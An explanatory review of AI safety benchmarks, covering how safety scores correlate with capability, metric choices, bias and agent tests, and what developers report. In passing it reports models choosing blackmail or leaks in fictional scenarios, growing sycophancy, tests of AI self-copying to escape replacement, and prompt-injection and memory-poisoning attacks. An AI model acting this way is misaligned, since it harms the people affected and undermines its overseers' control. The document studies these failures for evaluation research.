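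More capable models were better at recognising moral problems on ETHICS, a knowledge test, but they gave in to the user's preferred answer more often on the sycophancy test, which measures propensity. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge are likely to measure capability. They warn against assuming that every propensity test measures something else, and recommend checking each test's correlation with capability.

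Tests with the same label also differed in how they correlated with general capability. Ren and colleagues classed both ANLI and the jailbreak tests as adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberately difficult or hostile input, but the correlations had opposite signs. Among image tests, results on ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs that a standard network had misclassified, had a correlation of 0.979 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, while resistance to small, calculated changes in an image's pixels had a correlation of −0.418.

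A safety test's correlation with capability also depends on how the test is scored. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA and a judge rated only whether the answers were true, the correlation was 0.328. It rose to 0.729 when the score also required answers to be informative. The second rule gives no credit for replies such as "I have no comment", which the first counts as truthful.

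The finding that around half of safety tests follow capability depends partly on what counts as a safety test. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, the set of very hard science questions, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Other researchers had used both to study how people might supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Ren and colleagues also included Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment with human preferences. If these three were counted as capability tests instead, a smaller share of safety tests would follow capability.

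### Why two measures of calibration disagree

Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the root mean square (RMS) calibration error and the Brier score. The RMS calibration error resembles HELM's expected calibration error, but it is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score compares the probabilities a model assigns with the correct answer to each question. Lower is better on both, so Ren and colleagues reversed them before correlating them with accuracy on the same benchmark, rather than with the general capability score.

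Across the chat models on MMLU, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score and 0.201 with the RMS error. The correlations for image classifiers were similar, at 0.985 and 0.152.

The reason becomes clear when the Brier score is split into two parts. Take all the answers a model gives with confidence $c$, and let $a$ be the share that are correct. Let $Z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score for these answers is the average of $(Z - c)^2$. Since $Z - c = (Z - a) + (a - c)$, and $Z - a$ averages zero, the cross term disappears when the expression is squared and averaged:

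$$E[(Z - c)^2] = (a - c)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

The first part of the Brier score is the squared calibration error. The second, which Ren and colleagues call the refinement term, depends only on how often the answers are right. A perfectly calibrated model can still have a poor Brier score if it is often unsure.

Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly and always states 50% confidence. Its RMS calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$. Another model answers 90% correctly and always states 100% confidence. Its RMS calibration error is 0.10, but its Brier score is $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$. The second model therefore has the better Brier score, even though the first is better calibrated.

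In this simplified version, $a(1-a)$ is largest at 50% accuracy, so a weak model that improved from 25% to 50% could get a worse score. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by using a version that averages the squared error over all the answer options. On a four-option test, a perfectly calibrated model that always spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other three options scores 0.188 at 25% accuracy, 0.167 at 50% and 0.047 at 90%. Accuracy varies widely between small and large models, so it can easily account for most of the difference between their scores.

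The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways to calibrate a single model, where accuracy stays about the same. But because the score mixes accuracy and calibration, evaluators who use it to compare different models might wrongly conclude that calibration adds almost no information beyond accuracy, and stop measuring it.

The correlation between RMS calibration error and accuracy also varies by benchmark. For chat models, it was 0.386 on the medical test and 0.479 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The PIQA figure is above Ren and colleagues' limit for a low correlation. Average calibration error was also 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models, so training a model to be a more useful assistant could make its calibration worse.

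### Keeping the tests that others discard

Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety tests whose scores do not correlate with general capability. Databricks and Hugging Face did nearly the opposite when they filtered tests by monotonicity. Ren and colleagues would probably consider a safety test that passed those filters easy to use for safetywashing, because a developer could improve the score just by training a larger model.

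Monotonicity filters help developers compare training methods, while Ren and colleagues wanted to find safety problems that would remain as models improved. These aims conflict when people judge a model's safety with a suite built for comparing training methods.

A monotonicity filter can also reject a test with a very clear trend if scores fall as capability rises. For example, more capable chat models were more sycophantic, so they scored lower on resisting sycophancy. The result can depend on an arbitrary choice of scoring. WMDP would probably pass the filter as a capability test that counts correct answers, but would fail as a safety test that counts wrong answers, even though both scores contain the same information.

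*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an Alignment Forum post by Ren and colleagues' team, applies Sutton's argument about computing power to safety. It argues that ordinary AI development will tend to improve any property that improves as models become more capable, so safety researchers should work on the problems that will remain. The post applies this advice only to tests that researchers try to improve their scores on, not to tests that check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

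This is a reasonable way to divide research effort, but it is a weaker reason to stop testing a property. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.81 between TruthfulQA and capability means that a model's two ranks typically differ by between four and five places. A developer who looked only at capability scores could therefore miss that its model was unusually prone to repeating misconceptions for its level of capability. The correlation also doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do, so the property could still matter a great deal to users.

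The results support one part of the neglect hypothesis. Tests of sycophancy and jailbreak resistance don't simply rank models by capability, so selecting for tests that do could remove information that capability tests don't provide. Correlations between scores can't show whether evaluators have actually removed tests for this reason.

### Do tests of the same safety property agree?

Comparing a safety test with other tests of the same property can help show what it measures, which a low correlation with capability doesn't show. Desai and colleagues did this in 2026 with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They sorted 17 capability benchmarks into four concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks into seven, such as refusal, bias and privacy. After removing benchmarks with unreliable rankings, they analysed the remaining 48.

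The method relies on two expectations from the social sciences. Tests of the same concept should rank models similarly, and tests of different concepts should rank them less similarly.

Capability benchmarks for the same concept usually correlated with each other, but benchmarks for different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated just as strongly. Summarisation was the only capability concept clearly distinct from the others. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often had correlations near or below zero, including many pairs of refusal tests, bias tests, and tests of whether a model can identify unsafe content.

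Desai and colleagues then tried to predict, for each pair of benchmarks, which held-out questions a model would get right. One calculation gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and another gave it a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the calculation gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by about 0.012 for pairs of benchmarks on the same capability concept and by 0.032 for pairs on the same safety concept. Both gains are small, but they fit the rankings, in that a single ability describes capability tests better than safety tests.

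Safety tests can be good even if they agree only weakly with each other. For example, "bias" can refer to stereotypes in answers to questions or to unequal decisions about loans, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Desai and colleagues do not treat the low correlations as evidence that the tests are poorly constructed.

When developers shorten a suite by dropping a reasoning test, another reasoning or knowledge test will probably rank models in much the same way. But if they drop one of two bias tests, the other may not replace it, even though the suite still appears to cover bias.

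The way a test is scored can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those in which a language model graded free-text answers mostly grouped together. Rankings from a multiple-choice test of refusal were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from the model-graded refusal tests. Desai and colleagues predicted how well two tests agreed from whether they shared a score format and whether they shared a concept. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 compared with 0.138). When they distinguished only between model-graded tests and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

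Answer format might therefore account for part of Ren and colleagues' results, since eight of the 12 benchmarks in their capability score are multiple-choice, and so are the high-scoring versions of TruthfulQA and BBQ. But format can't explain all of the results. MT-Bench uses free-text answers graded by a language model and still correlated closely with capability, while the sycophancy test had fixed answer options and a strong negative correlation.

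### What BBQ measures

BBQ is an example of a test whose name can mislead. Its ambiguous questions, like the one about Maria and John at the gym, leave out the information needed to answer. Its disambiguated questions include that information. BBQ uses them as a comparison, to show what a model does when the text contains the answer.

Ren and colleagues found that, among chat models, the correlation between scores and capability was 0.768 for the disambiguated half of the questions and −0.373 for the ambiguous half. A model can answer the disambiguated questions by reading carefully, so higher scores on them may reflect better comprehension rather than less bias. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on these questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

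Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy, averaged over both halves of the benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The difference in average absolute correlation was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This result does not cover BBQ's separate bias score.

The finding makes BBQ's absence from DataComp-LM's CORE set seem less serious. DataComp-LM scored its tasks by accuracy, so including BBQ might have added another partial test of reasoning. BBQ would have been a better measure of stereotyping if the project had reported the bias score or the results on ambiguous questions separately.

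DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, gives a model facts about a person, including race and gender, and has it predict whether the person earns more than \$50,000 a year. The score gets worse as the predictions differ more between groups. Desai and colleagues found that its results were more closely related to those of knowledge tests than to those of bias tests, but models with higher knowledge scores tended to do worse on it. They suggest that such models may have learned more about real income inequalities and use that information in their predictions.

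Although some safety labels were doubtful, several over-refusal tests do seem to measure a shared property that capability scores miss. OR-Bench, one of these tests, agreed much more with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, with differences between 0.52 and 0.62.

### A safety score that a constant answer can earn

Agents raise similar questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of these, R-Judge, shows a model the record of an agent's actions and asks whether they were safe. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

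$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of records that are unsafe, $\pi$, so $F_1 = 2\pi/(1 + \pi)$. In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so $\pi$ is 0.527 and the model's $F_1$ is 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records, so giving the same answer for every record scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

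The choice of metric also changes whether R-Judge appears to measure capability. The correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. A developer who reported only F1 could present a gain in general capability as better judgement about safety. Reporting only the share of safe records recognised could reward a model that called everything safe.

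Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, and AgentHarm, which tests whether they carry out harmful tasks. The 18 models ranked differently on the three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe, the lowest share of any model. One possible reason is that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an agent may score well because it lacks the skill to finish.

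AgentHarm gave some of the best evidence that a safety test can measure something other than general capability. Wang and colleagues used a partial correlation to remove the effect of performance on MMLU and GPQA. Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. The two tests should agree, because both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The 95% interval, which allows for similarities between models from the same developer, ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and the interval would include zero if both had scored as very safe.

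### How the choice of models changes the result

Correlations can change greatly when researchers add more models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between AgentHarm scores and the share of safe records recognised on R-Judge, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

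They also placed models in fictional situations where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded 100 decisions by each model. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%. The correlation between capability and avoiding this behaviour was about −0.45 among the original 21 models, so more capable models tended to behave worse. It was 0.07 among 19 newer models and −0.16 across all 40.

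The evidence is too weak to conclude that developers fixed the problem in newer models. The 95% interval for the change in correlation between the original group and the full set ran from −0.25 to 0.78, so there may have been no real change. The correlation also differed between developers. It was 0.71 across five Anthropic models and 0.59 across eight OpenAI models, but −0.90 across five Qwen models and −1.00 across four Mistral models. These groups are tiny. With four models, a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 12. Still, models with similar capability scores varied widely in safety, which would make sense if developers' training choices mattered.

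Ren and colleagues' own results also suggest that a safety test's correlation with general capability can change with the models' training, even when the questions stay the same. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation was 0.308 for base models and −0.373 for chat models. For resistance to jailbreaks written by people, it was −0.792 for base models and −0.314 for chat models.

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that safety scores could rise with capability even if capability itself did nothing for safety, because more capable models usually come out later and their developers may have put more work into safety. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's negative correlation with capability could become positive. The commenter added that people could artificially lower a test's correlation by including more models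 with special safety training.

When Desai and colleagues ran 1,000 WMDP questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model refused 666 of them. They counted refusals as wrong answers, which are treated as safer on this test. The score therefore depended on both what the model knew and whether it would answer.

One of the post's authors agreed that a correlation does not show a cause and depends on which models and capability benchmarks are used. The author thought the method made most sense for models trained with similar techniques, or even from the same family. The author also defended it as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist. This reply is sensible, but it weakens the case for permanently labeling a benchmark as a capability test or a safety test.

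The commenter also asked why Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis instead of averaging the capability scores. The author replied that this method gives more weight to benchmarks that distinguish better between models, and expected a simple average to give similar results. But standardisation gives every benchmark the same spread, so a benchmark gets a high weight if its scores rise and fall with those of the others. The capability score therefore favours whatever the chosen benchmarks have in common.

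Another objection was that a correlation doesn't show how much a safety score changes as capability increases. In a simple linear comparison, the expected gain in a safety score for each standard deviation of capability is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the safety score. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected gain is nine points if the models' safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.9 points if the standard deviation is one point. Few developers would present a gain of 0.9 points as progress on safety. The author agreed that the variation in scores between models would be a more natural way to express this, and said the team had used correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark.

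Differences in models' prior training can also affect test results. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same extra training on each of 24 capability benchmarks before testing them. The first principal component then explained 86% of the variance in scores, up from 70%. Some of what looked like separate skills may therefore have been differences in how much the models had already practiced. Safety tests could have the same problem, but extra training would not work well as a remedy when the test measures a propensity. Training a model on examples of honest answers could change how honest it is, so the test would no longer describe the model that people use.

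### How much could be noise?

An unreliable test can also produce a low correlation. Statisticians describe the effect with the formula

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning how closely each would agree with a repeat of itself. Suppose a safety property has a true correlation of 0.80 with capability. If the capability score is perfectly reliable but the safety test has a reliability of only 0.25, the observed correlation will be 0.40. Ren and colleagues themselves say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

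To check whether the tests disagreed because of an unlucky choice of questions, Wang and colleagues split each test's questions in half at random and compared the model rankings from the two halves. The estimated reliability was at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain their disagreement. The blackmail and leaking scenarios agreed less well with each other, with an estimated reliability of 0.70, which would make a measured correlation about a sixth smaller than the true one. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so these checks don't show whether a second run would have produced different answers.

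With 26 chat models, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 in 95% of cases, so most of the correlations that Ren and colleagues call low are hard to distinguish from zero. Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.332, for example, is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. The real uncertainty is larger, because eight of the models belong to the Qwen-1.5 family and probably resemble one another.

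The strong negative correlations are more secure, since random error can't easily produce a value like −0.668. The same calculation gives a range of about −0.4 to −0.8 for sycophancy, and the result for base models was almost identical (−0.656). Desai and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation in a newer set of models, between capability tests and a group of tests for unsafe behaviour that combines sycophancy, weapons knowledge and other risky tendencies.

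## Which safety properties do benchmarks and release announcements leave out?

To find out whether developers use safety tests, researchers have counted the benchmarks that developers report when they release a model and sorted the questions in well-known benchmarks by the risks they cover. Correlations can show that a safety test measures something other than capability, but not whether developers use it. The results depend heavily on which documents and benchmarks the researchers examined.

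### What developers advertise

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records all 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Seven of the developers were American or European, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four were Chinese.

For 146 of these benchmarks (63.2%), all the mentions came from a single developer, and 89 appeared in the announcement of just one model. To find the most popular ones, Baack and colleagues calculated

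$$\text{popularity} = \sqrt{N_{\text{developers}} \times N_{\text{releases}}}$$

from the number of developers and the number of releases that mentioned each benchmark. If one developer mentions a benchmark in 25 releases, it scores 5. If five developers mention it in 25 releases between them, it scores about 11. A company that releases many models therefore has less influence on the ranking than it would in a simple count.

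AIME 2025, a set of problems from a mathematics competition, ranked first, followed by GPQA Diamond, a selection from the GPQA science questions, and the programming test LiveCodeBench. Ten of the top 15 benchmarks test mathematics at least in part, six test general reasoning and knowledge, and three test coding. Baack and colleagues give the share for mathematics as 41.7% because many benchmarks belong to several categories, and they divided by the 24 category labels rather than the 15 benchmarks.

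Baack and colleagues sorted all 231 benchmarks into 22 categories by what each benchmark's creators said it measured. None of the categories is for safety, and the researchers write that no benchmark addressed bias, potential harms or safety. For example, no developer mentioned a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

Three categories are closely related to safety. Factuality, with 11 benchmarks, includes whether a model avoids making things up. Rule adherence, with three, covers whether an agent follows a set of rules when it uses tools, and health, with two, covers the accuracy and safety of answers to medical questions. Mathematics, by comparison, has 51. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was the eighth most popular benchmark overall, so if honesty counts as a safety property, the announcements do cover safety a little. The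 lack of a safety category isn't separate evidence of a gap, because Baack and colleagues built their categories from the benchmarks that developers had chosen to mention.

The study's most important limit is that it covers press releases and company blogs but not system cards, where developers publish most of their safety results. Baack and colleagues left out system cards because they wanted to know how developers present their models to the public, so their findings can't show how much safety testing a company does.

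Developers commonly leave out a test because it lacks an agreed standard or is too new, but these reasons don't explain well why safety tests are left out. Developers mentioned 146 benchmarks that none of their competitors used. They also advertised results on strategic planning benchmarks in 2025, the same year that all 12 of those benchmarks came out.

Doubts about the quality of safety benchmarks don't convincingly explain their omission either, because companies kept citing Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, after researchers questioned its answers. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the test and estimated that 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of this benchmark in Baack and colleagues' data came after the review. A simpler explanation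 is that companies use announcements to persuade customers that a model is useful, and a high score in mathematics does this better than a low rate of bias.

Companies also write more of the tests themselves, which lets them choose the criteria as well as report the scores. Across all the benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. These percentages count people, so a paper with hundreds of authors has a large effect on them. Counting benchmarks instead of people avoids this problem. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and about half of those 36 dated from 2025.

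### How GPQA changed its purpose

GPQA Diamond was the most popular benchmark among the American and European developers, but Baack and colleagues explain that GPQA's creators wanted to support research on scalable oversight, not to rank models. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose answers people can't easily check.

Such research needs questions with a known answer that the supervisor can't find. GPQA therefore consists of science questions that experts could answer but non-experts could not, even with material easily found online. In an experiment, a non-expert can work with an AI system and try to decide whether its answer is right, and researchers can then check that decision against the experts' answer.

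Developers use the same questions without the supervisor and report how many the model answers correctly, which measures capability. If a model gets 90% right, an oversight experiment would measure how often a non-expert accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. Two models could both score 90% even if one argued for its wrong answers so persuasively that people rarely caught them.

A GPQA score doesn't measure how well people supervise a model, so Baack and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a high score implies the model has outgrown human oversight. A high score does mean that supervision matters more, because a non-expert can no longer rely on knowing more than the model does.

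GPQA's history shows that a safety-related test can become popular while its reported results stop covering the property it was meant to help with. One practical reason is that developers can score multiple-choice answers automatically, while an oversight experiment requires many hours of work from human participants.

### Safety results across whole releases

Desai and colleagues checked 11 commercial releases and found that four included a safety test from their sample. The table lists the tests. Developers have since replaced these models.

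| Release | Date | Safety tests from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | BBQ accuracy, the only bias test |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Sycophancy; WMDP (knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | BBQ accuracy, one of two bias tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | BBQ accuracy, the only bias test |
| Seven others, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba | April 2025 to March 2026 | None |

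Baack and colleagues found no bias test in the 2025 announcements, yet GPT-5 appears here with a BBQ result. This is probably because OpenAI published the result in the system card.

Developers report accuracy on the bias test BBQ more often than its separate bias score, and BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. The bias measure that remained in these releases therefore tends to improve with capability, as the neglect hypothesis predicts. But developers may also have chosen BBQ because it is well known, free and easy to score, and three releases from two companies are very little evidence. xAI also reported sycophancy and WMDP results for Grok 4.1, which counts against the hypothesis because more capable models tended to do worse on both in Ren and colleagues' results.

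*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, compares which results leading developers report from a fixed list of benchmarks. Almost all reported results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench, but few did so on responsible-AI benchmarks, which include tests of safety and fairness. According to AI News, most entries in the chapter's table of responsible-AI benchmarks are empty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of these benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks.

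An empty entry may mean that a developer used a different jailbreak test, possibly one of its own. Customers still can't compare two models on a property if each company measures it differently. Stanford HAI also notes that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. Part of the gap is therefore a lack of shared tests, which no single developer can fix by publishing more results.

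The widest search for missing results is Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They examined developers' reports on 186 models, including technical papers, system cards, blogs and press releases. They then compared these with 248 sources published after release, most of them by outside researchers. In each source they looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
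- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- differences in performance between groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously. The study included system cards, so its results are stronger evidence than a count based on announcements. It left out joint evaluations with outside bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, since these mostly concern dangers outside the seven subjects, such as biological weapons.

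Outsiders can't fill every gap in what developers report. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only its developer has authoritative records of where the training data came from, how much energy the model used, and what the content moderators earned.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers from companies and non-profit organisations about these disclosures. The interviews suggest that developers give them low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a rule. This is some of the best available evidence on motives, and it differs from what the neglect hypothesis proposes. By the developers' account, even a property unrelated to capability would get attention if a buyer asked for it.

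### Mapping benchmark questions to European risk categories

A developer might report many benchmarks and still miss a serious risk if the questions don't cover it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark questions with 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. These include offensive cyber capabilities, evading human oversight and discriminatory bias.

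Prandi and colleagues began with the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. All five reported results on MMLU, but only two reported results on BBQ and only two on TruthfulQA. The researchers then chose six benchmarks, containing 194,955 questions in total, for closer study: MMLU, BBQ, TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, and Humanity's Last Exam.

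No team could read that many questions, so Prandi and colleagues used a language model to label them. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers compared three models with the experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If a model and the experts agree on 95% of labels when they would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so Prandi and colleagues used it to label the full set. A question could receive more than one label.

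| Property in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
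| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding or conflicting with other AI systems | 0 |

BBQ supplied 96.4% of the bias questions. If BBQ measures bias poorly, almost everything these six benchmarks reveal about bias is in doubt.

The large numbers in the table greatly overstate how well benchmarks test for hallucination and misalignment. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, counted because a wrong answer is a false statement. This treats a model that doesn't know something the same as one that invents an answer. MMLU also dominates the count because Prandi and colleagues included 115,700 of its questions, although its test set has only about 14,000. The rest are mainly practice questions, on which developers don't report scores. Most of the misalignment questions test knowledge of ethical theories, and a model can describe a theory correctly without acting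 on it.

The labels for Humanity's Last Exam look wrong. The labelling model marked 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, the same number as tests of hallucination, and 1,855 as tests of reliability. Prandi and colleagues conclude that harmful use is a high priority in the exam. But Baack and colleagues report that 41% of the exam is mathematics and that most of the rest covers other academic subjects. The model probably gave most of the questions the same three labels.

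This mistake affects the totals for whole risks. Prandi and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of the questions concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and more than half of those come from the doubtful label. They also put coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2%, but they got that figure by adding overlapping categories. Most of the total consists of questions labelled for hallucination, so a physics question in MMLU can count as coverage of manipulation.

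The zeros are more believable, mainly because these benchmarks mostly consist of exam questions, which can't show whether an agent hides its actions from a supervisor. The check against human experts does little to support the zeros. A sample of 597 questions would probably contain none of the 17 questions about weapons, so the experts could not measure how well the model recognises such rare cases.

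The choice of benchmarks limits the study more than the labelling does. Prandi and colleagues' own list shows that OpenAI and Anthropic reported SecureBio, a biosecurity test, but the study's six benchmarks don't include it. They also left out coding benchmarks, which bear on automated AI research. They acknowledge that developers hire outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research for specialised and often confidential tests, but argue that such tests give the public nothing to check. That is a fair criticism of public accountability, but a zero in the table doesn't mean that nobody has tested for the risk.

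### What safety benchmarks leave unmeasured

Even benchmarks designed for safety have gaps. Yu and colleagues counted 170 that were limited to predefined risks. Another 33 searched for new examples of a familiar risk, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one got past a model's safeguards. Five covered problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, such as failure on unfamiliar data.

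Many benchmarks also leave out the severity of harm. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. On a pass or fail test, a model that writes one mild insult gets the same score as a model that gives one set of instructions for making a poison.

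A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests involving violence or extremism and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it looks slightly safer on sexual content. But requests for sexual content were about seven times as common in real conversations. Adjusting for this, about 1.5 of every 1,000 queries would be unrefused requests involving violence or extremism, and about nine would be unrefused requests for sexual content. Yu and colleagues report 11.5 and 1.2, which do not follow from their own formula and inputs.

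Many safety tests also ask a model what it would do instead of observing what it does. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads a short story about its own replacement, is told that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent in a real company would have to work out that it was being replaced and could copy itself from emails, chat messages and files, most of them about something else. It would also have the tools to make the copy.

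Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to such questions are unlikely to predict an agent's behaviour, because the agent receives different information, can take different actions and interacts with its surroundings over time. They admit that the evidence is preliminary. A questionnaire could still be useful if researchers showed that its results matched the behaviour of agents built on the same models, but until then a good score is weak evidence about how agents will behave.

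Short tests can also miss failures that arise over long use. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe how an attacker can spread a harmful request over many harmless-looking messages, or plant false information in an agent's memory to affect a later session. A benchmark that starts each question afresh could not detect either one. They present no new data and do not estimate how common these failures are.

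### Testing through a single interface

Developers and researchers usually test models through an API, which lets one program send questions to another. Most people use a chat page, which may add hidden instructions and content filters. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) checked whether the two give the same results.

They asked GPT-5.3 Instant 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. They used both the API and the ChatGPT page, with web search on and off, and asked every question three times in each condition, for a total of 4,812 responses.

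| Accuracy | API | Chat page |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Web search made the answers less accurate in every case. On SafetyBench, it also reversed which of the two interfaces was more accurate, so a developer who tested only the API without search would have been wrong about which one was more accurate for people who use search. The differences between interfaces on BBQ were small enough to be due to chance.

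Accuracy also doesn't measure consistency. Suppose one model always answers the same 80% of questions correctly, while another has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Both score about 80%. But if each question has two possible answers and is asked three times, the second model will change its answer on about 48% of the questions. Encarnación and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Instant changed its answer on between 6% and 21% of questions, depending on the test and condition.

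With search on, the two interfaces also cited mostly different sources. Only about 4% of the web pages cited in the text of the answers to a given question appeared in answers from both interfaces. A user checking an answer may therefore see quite different evidence from what a tester saw.

Encarnación and colleagues are most worried that the model sometimes declined a question once and answered it on another attempt. They argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That may be true of dangerous requests, but their evidence is thin. The model declined only six times in the study, on four BBQ questions that mentioned age, religion or ethnicity. None of these questions asked for dangerous help, so declining them protected nobody. The study also covers only one model over one week.

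### Which gaps are neglect?

Neglect can mean that no suitable test exists, that developers don't use or report an existing test, or that a reported result affects no decision. The table gives the form of neglect that best fits each gap and the strongest rival explanation.

| Gap | Closest form of neglect | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety results in announcements | Tests exist but go unreported there | System cards contain many of the results |
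| Bias, apart from BBQ accuracy | Tests exist but developers seldom report them | BBQ is familiar and cheap |
| How well people can supervise a model | Developers use the questions for another purpose | Cost of human participants |
| Training data, energy use and labour | Developers have the facts but seldom publish them | Confidentiality |
| Knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | Tests exist outside the famous benchmarks | Confidentiality |
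| Evading oversight and self-replication | Famous benchmarks have no suitable test | Confidential outside tests; cost of realistic trials |
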